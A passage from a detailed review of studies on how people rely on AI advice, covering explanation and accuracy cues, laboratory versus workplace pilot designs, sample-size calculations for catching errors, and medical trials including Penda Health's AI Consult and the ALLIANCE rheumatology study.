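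Later experiments, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have used the same measures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples increased RAIR compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Researchers who measured only RAIR would have recommended the examples, even though the examples also made people more likely to give up right answers.

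A single score for appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. But people did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The explanations made them follow the AI somewhat more often overall, with no sign that this effect depended on whether the AI was right.

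### Telling physicians how accurate the model is

Direct information about accuracy might help people recognise errors if explanations do not reliably do so. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. The trial followed *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which faulty recommendations lowered physicians' scores.

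The new trial randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations with nothing added.

The other group also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

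The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the combined cues helped, although the benefit could be very small or large.

The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician in the treatment group received both. Benchmark accuracy can help a physician calibrate her trust, but it can't show her which of six recommendations is faulty. It may even mislead her in a trial like this one, where half the recommendations were wrong, because a high benchmark score would suggest that most were sound. The case-specific rating could help her find the faulty ones, so it seems more likely to explain the benefit. To separate the effects, researchers would need two more groups, each given only one cue.

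The 7.6 points are also a difference in overall scores across all six vignettes, so they could reflect better resistance to the three faulty recommendations, more use of the three sound ones, or both. A hospital would need to know how well the traffic light worked on naturally occurring errors. Three other models may easily spot an error that a researcher inserted but fail to flag one that they would have made themselves. Shi and colleagues found that two recent models tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests that this could happen often.

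### Different aids for different tasks

Even an accurate cue may help with one kind of work and not another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first released in April 2026, Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested several forms of help in three experiments. All the participants were university students with backgrounds in science or engineering.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing an explanation. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

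| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's choice | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students more confident but no more accurate. Researchers can't convert a confidence rating of 3.81 into a probability of being right, so they can't tell from these figures whether the students were overconfident. To study answer calibration, researchers should ask participants to give their confidence as a percentage.

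The students also adopted the AI's choice less often when they were more confident in a different answer of their own. They adopted it 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. This is sensible only if people are more often right when they feel sure.

The experiment also shows that researchers can easily miscalibrate their own participants. The students read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but this figure combined two systems. DCNet, a network built for the puzzles, had scored 87.9% on a standard test set, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved ten of 16 puzzles, or 62.5%. A student who believed the stated figure would have expected too much of Claude.

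The other two experiments showed the AI's choice at once, either by itself or with one form of additional help. In one, 100 students solved visual puzzles, with 20 of them working alone. In the other, 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers selected the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. These are some of the results:

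| Task | Help in addition to the AI's choice | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

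On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% to 55.5% in the other groups. On the puzzles, showing probabilities seemed to work best, with 60.5% of answers right, but the differences between forms of help were not statistically significant. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence that explanations helped on the LSAT questions is much stronger than the evidence that probabilities helped most on the puzzles.

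Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations work better for verbal arguments than for visual patterns. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and different kinds of explanation. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, which may have made it easier for students to notice a better one. In the illegal-content experiment, seeing arguments for several legal provisions may have helped people resist wrong suggestions in the same way.

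The students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations also did better than its 60% on the selected questions, but this doesn't establish complementarity, because the LSAT experiment had no unaided group. The researchers also chose questions that ChatGPT-5 often got wrong, so students had more errors to correct than they would in ordinary use. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong advice, probably because of a copying error, so the second comparison needs checking.

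DCNet often spread its probabilities over several puzzle options, while ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had used DCNet's choice whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the next, and the student's answer otherwise. They based this on the answers of the 20 students who had seen the probabilities and did not test the rule on a new group. The rule would probably have improved accuracy less on the LSAT questions, because it would have accepted many of the wrong answers to which ChatGPT-5 gave high probabilities.

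## Laboratory cohorts and workplace pilots compared

Most experiments on calibration and reliance gave prepared tasks to recruited participants, many of them students. The law firm wants to know how its own lawyers will do with its own clients' leases. It can draw on two kinds of study. A laboratory cohort is a group of participants who do prepared tasks under controlled conditions. A pilot is a limited trial in which the usual staff use a tool on real cases. Researchers can assign people or tasks at random in either. METR's first study of programmers randomly assigned real tasks, which makes it closer to a pilot than to a laboratory experiment.

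| | Laboratory cohort | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Researchers choose it, usually well above the tool's own | The tool's own rate, which nobody knows at the start |
| Reference answer | Experts agree on it in advance | It arrives late or never |
| Statistical power | Each participant can see several errors | Most outputs are sound, so errors accumulate slowly |
| Stakes and workload | Mistakes cost little and nobody interrupts | Real consequences, deadlines and other work |
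| Risk to patients or clients | None | Errors can reach them |
| Main cost | Writing cases and recruiting participants | Installing the tool, training staff and auditing their work |
| Delay | Weeks or months of data collection | Usually months or longer |

The advantages and weaknesses of laboratory studies both come mostly from researchers preparing the cases. Researchers know the right answer to each case because they removed the complications that make real cases hard.

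### Who takes part

Online volunteers are the cheapest participants. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends them as one way to run "Centaur Evaluations", which test a person and a model together. Everyone uses the same interface and has the same limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Volunteers are suitable when the tool is for the public, as in the Oxford trial of medical advice. They are poor substitutes for lawyers, because someone who has never read a lease won't notice that a summary omits the restoration clause.

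Students know some of the subject and are easier to recruit than professionals. But advice, whether good or bad, may affect their performance more than it would an expert's. In the breast-imaging experiment, wrong risk estimates misled many junior residents but hardly affected the senior ones. If the firm tested its summaries on law students, it would probably underestimate the share of errors its partners would catch.

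Practising professionals have the right skills, but volunteers may not be typical. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a voice assistant on 13 board-certified family doctors, whom they recruited through a link shared with Madrid's health service and on social media. The doctors' median age was 30 and their median experience was six years, so a hospital with older staff can't assume that its doctors would respond the same way.

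Laboratory participants also have less reason to be careful. The Madrid doctors, for example, received no pay. Paying for correct answers might help, though it would not recreate the fear of harming a patient or the pressure of a full waiting room. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives may change participants' performance dramatically.

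### How many errors a study needs

Suppose the firm is considering software that highlights likely errors in lease summaries, and wants to know whether it raises the lawyers' catch rate from 45% to 60%. Half the lawyers would get the highlights and half would not. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of errors each group, or arm, must see:

errors per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

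The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With catch rates of 60% and 45%, the result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 errors per arm. Summaries without errors don't count towards the 170.

The formula treats every error as independent evidence, but some lawyers are more careful than others, so six errors seen by one lawyer are less informative than six seen by six lawyers. If each lawyer sees *m* errors and the correlation between results from the same lawyer is *ρ*, researchers multiply the required number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With six errors each and a correlation of 0.15, the multiplier is 1.75, so the firm needs about 298 errors per arm, or 50 lawyers seeing six errors each.

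In a laboratory, the firm can seed the 170 errors needed per arm. In a pilot where 2% of summaries are faulty, it would have to audit 8,500 summaries per arm to find that many, which would take more than 2,800 hours at twenty minutes each. Allowing for the correlation raises the number to about 14,900 summaries per arm.

A longer pilot can't fully make up for having too few lawyers. However many errors each lawyer sees, one lawyer's results provide less information than 1/*ρ* independent errors, about 6.7 here, so the firm needs at least 26 lawyers per arm. With 30 per arm, each would have to review about 1,650 summaries to see the required 33 errors. A firm with only 20 per arm could never reach 80% power with this design. It would do better to have each lawyer work with the highlights in some weeks and without them in others, so that differences between lawyers largely cancel out.

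Decision time is much easier to measure in a pilot than missed errors, because reviewers spend time on every summary but can miss errors only in the summaries that contain them. A small pilot can produce a fairly precise estimate of the time saved and almost no information about missed errors. A manager who sees only the time estimate may conclude that the tool is safe.

Many published trials are no larger than this example requires. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 medical trials and found a median of 100 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two arms, is just large enough to detect a rise in error detection from 45% to 60%, provided that each participant sees six errors.

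Researchers disagree about whether to make significance tests stricter or drop them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of errors required from 170 to about 289, before allowing for correlation. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers tried out a protocol on volunteers and decided that formal hypothesis tests made no sense for such studies, and that describing how AI changes people's behaviour was more useful.

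Small studies are useful for description. The Oxford group learned why patients got poor advice partly by reading 30 conversations closely. But the firm needs more than descriptions to decide whether to pay for highlighting. With 20 errors per arm, the 95% confidence interval around a 15-point difference would extend about 30 points either way. *STREAM* recommends that researchers with small samples state clearly what their study had the power to show.

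### Design choices in four medical experiments

Even a large experiment may not measure what a hospital wants to know. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. Participants who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

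The researchers prepared GPT-5's suggestions in advance and did not change them. This kept differences in prompting from affecting the result, but it also means the trial can't show how well doctors would describe a case to GPT-5 themselves.

The control group also had no outside source of information. The Madrid experiment similarly barred outside aids in both conditions. Both studies therefore compare AI with the doctor's own knowledge, whereas a hospital needs to compare it with the references its doctors already use. When Goh and colleagues let their control group use such references, GPT-4 added only two percentage points. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the lack of such references partly explains why their result was better.

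*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with themselves and had no separate control group. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then diagnosed the same 40 again on the same day with a model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among intermediate physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones.

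This design needs fewer participants because each physician serves as their own comparison. But in the second round, the physicians had another look at each case as well as the model's help, and they may have remembered their first answers. Some might have kept a wrong answer to appear consistent, and others might have solved a case without the model because they had kept thinking about it.

In two of the randomised trials, the assisted group first answered each case alone, and the results show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. In the nephrology trial, that group got only 25.4% right before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, about 12 points less than the control group. Its score rose 32 points after it saw the suggestions, but that was only 20 points above the control group's. The low starting score may be due to chance, or participants who knew that help was coming may have tried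 less hard at first.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, the discrepancy went the other way. Judging from the reported confidence and calibration figures, students in the ChatGPT group got about 46% of cases right before using it, compared with 32.4% in the control group. Their gain was therefore about 31 percentage points over their own earlier score and 45 over the control group's.

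The orthopaedic study can't provide the second kind of estimate. The model probably caused much of the improvement, since the physicians could look nothing up between rounds and people seldom come up with the name of an unfamiliar disease by looking at a case again, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk of recall bias and call for studies with random assignment, different cases, or a washout period long enough for participants to forget the cases. A simpler improvement would be to have some of the physicians diagnose the cases a second time without the model.

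The rheumatology trial had 68 students but only three cases, all from public teaching materials, and the results varied by case. On the first, 85.3% of the ChatGPT group and none of the control group ranked the right diagnosis first. The second described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, but ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis. The share of students in the ChatGPT group with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before consulting ChatGPT to 52.9% afterwards.

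The average benefit therefore depended heavily on which three cases the researchers used. Recruiting 680 students would have made the result for those cases more precise without making it a better guide to other patients. The finding that assisted students did better than ChatGPT alone (77.5% compared with 71.6%) has the same limitation, and the difference amounts to six correct answers out of 102.

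Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose 40 difficult cases. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the voice assistant and 62.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The benefit appeared mainly in the harder cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. If that pattern is real, the average benefit could be much smaller in an ordinary clinic, where most cases are easier.

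But the pattern may be partly an artefact. The researchers measured a case's difficulty by how often unassisted doctors in the same experiment got it wrong, and they had only about three unassisted consultations per case. If three doctors happened to get an ordinary case wrong, it would count as hard, and the assistant would seem to help a great deal with it. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

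The Madrid experiment used the assistant's own errors rather than seeded ones. The assistant also generated suggestions when doctors could not see them, so researchers could count how often doctors independently reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant. The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not allow this count.

When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for those who could not see it. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37. This difference is worrying. The study was large enough to detect the assistant's benefit, but it included only about 50 assistant errors in each condition, far too few to establish whether seeing a wrong suggestion makes doctors more likely to give that diagnosis.

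The researchers could obtain these results from 13 doctors because they randomised cases, so each doctor worked both with and without the assistant. But they did not balance the assignment, and each doctor had between seven and 15 assisted consultations out of 20. The results also need independent confirmation because the researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Participants in the nephrology trial could stop at any time and completed 556 of a possible 970 evaluations. The estimated benefit of GPT-5 was at least as large among those who finished all ten cases as among all participants, which is reassuring. But people who give up on unpaid case studies may also be the ones who would lose patience with the tool at work.

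### What can go wrong in a pilot

A pilot removes many of these doubts about realism, but researchers have less control over who uses the tool. If the firm gives highlighting software to half its lawyers, the others may ask a colleague to run their summaries through it. If a fifth of the control group's summaries get highlights this way, the group's catch rate rises from 45% to 48%, the apparent benefit falls from 15 points to 12, and the number of errors needed per arm rises from 170 to about 267.

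The problem also occurs in laboratories. *STREAM* points out that participants in a control group can use commercial AI after hours. Cusacovich and colleagues accepted at most one doctor per clinic to keep participants from influencing one another.

A firm can instead give the software to whole offices and compare them with offices that don't have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising in units that match how people influence each other. But lawyers in the same office share habits and clients, so the firm needs more lawyers to detect the same effect than if it randomised them individually. With only one office in each group, it couldn't distinguish the effect of the software from any other difference between the offices.

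People may also refuse to work without the tool. METR's developers withheld some of the tasks they expected AI to speed up, so METR has considered assigning AI to developers rather than to individual tasks. Each developer would then use AI for everything or for nothing, and would have less reason to withhold particular tasks. But more people would probably decline to take part, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

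Staff often behave differently when they know someone is studying them. A lawyer who expects an audit may check every clause for the first few weeks. If both groups know about the audit, the comparison may still be fair, but both catch rates will be higher than usual. The firm can reduce the effect by running the pilot longer and sampling ordinary files for the audit after the work is finished.

Software updates are harder to manage because the supplier may change the model without asking the firm. If a new version arrives halfway through a six-month pilot and highlights twice as many errors, the overall result will combine the effects of two different products. The Madrid team froze its assistant for the whole experiment, and researchers running a pilot can sometimes pay for access to a fixed version. But keeping patients on the old version may be unethical if the update corrects a dangerous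 fault. Researchers should at least record which version produced each output and decide in advance how to analyse the results if the version changes.

The hardest problem is often the lack of a reference answer. If a doctor sends a patient home without a scan, nobody may learn that the diagnosis was wrong. The AI can also affect which patients get scans. If it leads doctors to order more, the assisted group will have more confirmed diagnoses and may appear sicker, even when both groups are equally ill. Researchers can avoid this by having experts review a random sample of all cases, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. Experts working from records will still miss anything that nobody wrote down.

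### Results that arrive after the model has gone

The Madrid team collected its data using GPT-4o in April and May 2025 and published the results about sixteen months later, in September 2026. The rheumatology trial, which also used GPT-4o, finished in March 2025 and was published a year later. Bentegeac and colleagues published their trial of GPT-5 three months before the Madrid results appeared.

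Pilots usually take longer than laboratory studies because staff need training and patients' outcomes take time to emerge. That leaves time for models and users' familiarity with AI to change. For *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how much AI helps its users. The interviewees reported that both changed quickly enough to strain the usual assumptions of an experiment. After a year, a control group using its "normal tools" may be using more AI than the assisted group did at the start.

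Some findings from a trial should still hold after the model it tested is replaced. For example, if one warning display helps people find omissions and another does not, that may also be true with the next model. The exact share of errors people catch is more likely to change, because it depends on which errors the model makes and how often. If researchers keep the cases, scoring rules and software ready, they can repeat the trial with new participants when a new model appears. They should keep some cases unpublished, because a later model might have learned the published ones in training.

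A hospital shouldn't ignore a trial just because it tested an older model. If doctors in the trial rejected half of the older model's correct suggestions, the newer model's supplier should have to show that its users do better.

### From benchmark to pilot

The firm can avoid much of the cost and risk by testing in stages. It might first use a benchmark to discard models that can't read leases at all. It could then have the best model summarise current leases as they arrive, with experts auditing a sample of the summaries and no lawyer seeing them. This gives the error rate, *q*, on the firm's own documents without exposing clients to the errors.

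Next, the firm can test its lawyers on summaries with known errors, using planted errors at first and then real ones collected from the silent run. This measures the catch rate, *h*, and shows whether changes such as highlighting help. Testing with simulated users may reveal interface faults beforehand, but it can't measure the lawyers' catch rate.

The two figures give a predicted escape rate for a pilot. If *q* is 2% and *h* is 60%, that rate is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. Suppose an audit of the pilot finds a model error in 1.4% of the finished summaries. If *q* is still 2%, the lawyers are catching only 30% of errors at work, perhaps because they are busy or because errors are rarer than in the test.

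Checking a prediction also takes less data than measuring everything again. To tell an escape rate of 1.4% from a predicted 0.8%, with the same power and significance level as before, the firm would need to audit about 2,100 finished summaries, compared with 8,500 per arm. The true number is higher because the prediction is uncertain and each lawyer writes many summaries. The firm would still need a comparison group to find out whether the lawyers would have done better without the model.

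The first pilot should be small, with a second lawyer checking summaries before they go to clients. This protects the clients, but the first lawyer may check less carefully if she knows that someone else will look. The firm should score the version she hands over and later reduce the second checks to a random sample. It should also decide before the pilot what escape rate would end it, because after months of paying for the software the firm will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

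Once the tool is in wider use, the firm can compare versions by assigning them at random, as websites do in A/B tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends running such tests in real workflows and recording both the outcomes and the resources used. Like METR's comparison of two Anthropic models, these tests don't require a group working without the tool, so they can't show whether either version is better than no tool at all.

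### Reporting guidelines

Other hospitals and firms can learn from a trial only if its report describes what people used and how they used it. CONSORT is the main guideline for reporting randomised trials in medicine, and its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items, including the version of the AI, how people interacted with it and the errors it made. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial, including how they will handle updates to the AI.

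Many researchers don't follow these guidelines. In the review by Ko and colleagues, only 23.0% of reports fully described the AI version. A full description had to include details such as whether the version changed during the trial, so the other reports may still have named a model. Only 36.5% fully reported performance errors, and 27.0% gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the others, though this may be because careful researchers are more likely to cite it.

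Some of the gaps come from the CONSORT-AI guideline. None of the reports fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input. The guideline's committee had in mind systems that read scans or heart signals, where a technician can reject a blurred image. With a chatbot, the input is whatever the user types. Ko and colleagues therefore want a new extension for generative AI, under which researchers would also report system prompts, model settings and how participants accessed the model. Two newer guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, cover generative models but were not written for randomised trials.

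For studies of human outcomes, the guidelines omit a more basic measure, the number of AI errors that users caught. CONSORT-AI covers the AI's errors but has no item for this number, so a hospital could be unable to calculate *h* even from a report that satisfies every item.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 recommendations for trials in any field, including fixing the model version and monitoring whether participants keep to their assigned condition. A firm planning a pilot could use it as a checklist, though it is a workshop paper and not an agreed standard. *STREAM* mainly covers tests of models without users, and its advice on studies with people is provisional.

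### Following teams for months

In *AI benchmarks are broken. Here's what we need instead* (MIT Technology Review, 31 March 2026), Angela Aristidou, a management scholar at University College London, proposes that evaluations follow teams for months as they use AI, rather than stop at a single test. According to AInauten News's summary, she argues that comparing an AI with an individual person on isolated tasks does not show how AI performs in complex workplaces.

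Her proposal addresses effects that even a good laboratory experiment would miss. For example, an experiment that timed each programmer alone would have missed the extra reviewing that coding agents caused in the study of 718 firms. Following a team for months could also show whether lawyers become complacent after a long run of sound summaries, or whether junior lawyers stop learning to read leases because they rarely have to.

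A team may make fewer mistakes six months after adopting the tool because it hired a better lawyer or took on simpler work. To estimate the tool's effect, researchers need similar teams without it for comparison. Because the unit of study is the team, ten teams of eight people provide much less evidence than 80 independent participants.

A workplace pilot can give every team the tool, but in random order. Each month another team starts using it, and researchers compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Managers may find this easier to accept than denying the tool to half their staff, and they can halt the rollout if errors rise. With ten teams, however, the last one starts nine months after the first, and by then the underlying model may have changed.

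## Trials in clinics and in legal work

In 2025 Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians an AI tool and compared their work with that of the other half across almost 40,000 visits by real patients. Trials of legal work have mostly been more like laboratory experiments, with law students as participants, but court penalties for lawyers who cite nonexistent cases provide another kind of evidence.

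### AI Consult at Penda Health

Most primary care patients in Kenya see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and treats people of every age. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda built for its officers. When an officer finishes a section of the electronic patient record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning the officer can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

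At Penda the model checks the officer's work, whereas in the lease example a person checks the model's draft. An officer's error remains if the model doesn't flag it or the officer dismisses the warning.

Penda allocated the tool by clinician rather than by patient, among 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated de-identified visit records for errors. The last two columns of the table below show approximate rates calculated from the published reductions.

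| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Rate without tool | Rate with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The reviewers evidently applied a strict standard, since they found a treatment error in nearly half of visits even with the tool. The errors that became less common included missing follow-up plans as well as wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines.

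The main weakness is that the reviewers saw only the records. A warning that leads an officer to write down a question she had already asked improves the record without improving the patient's care. History-taking, where this could most easily happen, showed the largest reduction in errors. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate visits, and its ratings showed larger reductions than the physicians' ratings did, 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. That may be because GPT-4.1 checks for the same details that GPT-4o prompts officers to record.

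In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

### Getting clinicians to use it

Officers had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, gave 85 of the model's responses one of the top two ratings, and found none harmful. The team also found many cases in which the officer hadn't acted on correct advice.

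Penda therefore made the new version run automatically and had to decide when it should run. In early tests, advice arrived as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, when the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Penda changed the check to run when an officer leaves a field in the record. It also relaxed the threshold for red alerts about incomplete histories, because officers would have learned to ignore alerts if there were too many. It preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice is of little use. A benchmark of medical knowledge would not have helped with any of these decisions.

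The tool had a larger effect after an induction period, when Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Korom and colleagues regard this encouragement as essential. It probably helped, but during the induction period Penda was also still changing the software, and the clinicians were getting used to it. To isolate the effect of encouragement, Penda would have had to encourage only some of the clinicians who had the tool.

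Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it. This may be because they became better clinicians or because they learned what to type to avoid a pop-up.

### A randomised trial at the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a later trial with an outcome that depends less on what officers write down. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The analysis covered 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025.

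The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know this either, independently judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement that remained after discussion.

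Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted figure favours the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic, Zimmerman, but 90 of the 675 at another, Pipeline. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of the officer, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The estimates for individual clinics support this explanation, since they favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, though each was very uncertain.

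The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial is good evidence against a large effect on patients within two weeks.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that the tool reduced errors in the records. Reviewers in the first study found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool, but in the trial treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty. Even if diagnostic errors had caused every failure, more than nine in ten of those errors would not have led to a recorded failure. Many infections clear up whatever the officer prescribes, and some mistakes take longer than two weeks to do harm.

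The panel also reviewed 2,000 records from the trial. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's text.

The trial found little change in what officers prescribed, which is harder to improve by better wording. Among patients with a fever, 42% of those seen with the tool and 46% of those seen without it received correct antibiotic treatment, which in some cases meant no antibiotics. The difference was well within chance. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the four cents per patient that the model cost to run. The researchers did this spending analysis after seeing the main results, and the four cents exclude the cost of building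 and supporting the software.

### Advice that officers did not follow

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and how officers responded to them. It rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, they rejected some or all of it in at least 521 of those 716.

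Underreliance therefore seems to have been a larger problem at Penda than automation bias. A better model would do little about that unless its advice were also easier to accept or act on. But the review covered only red alerts, so it didn't measure how often a green tick falsely reassured officers. False reassurance of this kind increased mistakes in the experiment on prescribing software.

The tool saved no time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and consultations with the tool were slightly longer overall.

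Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She said AI Consult helped her recognise a possible congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home. An average can hide such cases. A few of them could justify the tool, but the trial was too small to show how often they occur. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

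The control group may also have benefited somewhat from AI. Penda had introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024, so many of these officers had probably used it, and a configuration error briefly gave some of them the new version during the trial. Penda's regular audits and feedback also left less to improve than at an ordinary clinic. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical advice but had no role in running or analysing the trial.

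### Certified software that saved only time

The ALLIANCE trial found nearly the opposite pattern, with a large saving in time and no gain in accuracy. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system with the European CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) notes that their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

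The participants were 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The software is certified, but this was a laboratory study. Each physician diagnosed three written cases from published reports, with the published diagnosis as the reference answer. Half had access to Prof. Valmed. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the others could use anything except language models.

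Everyone first answered without help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the accuracy before and after.

| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis in top three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
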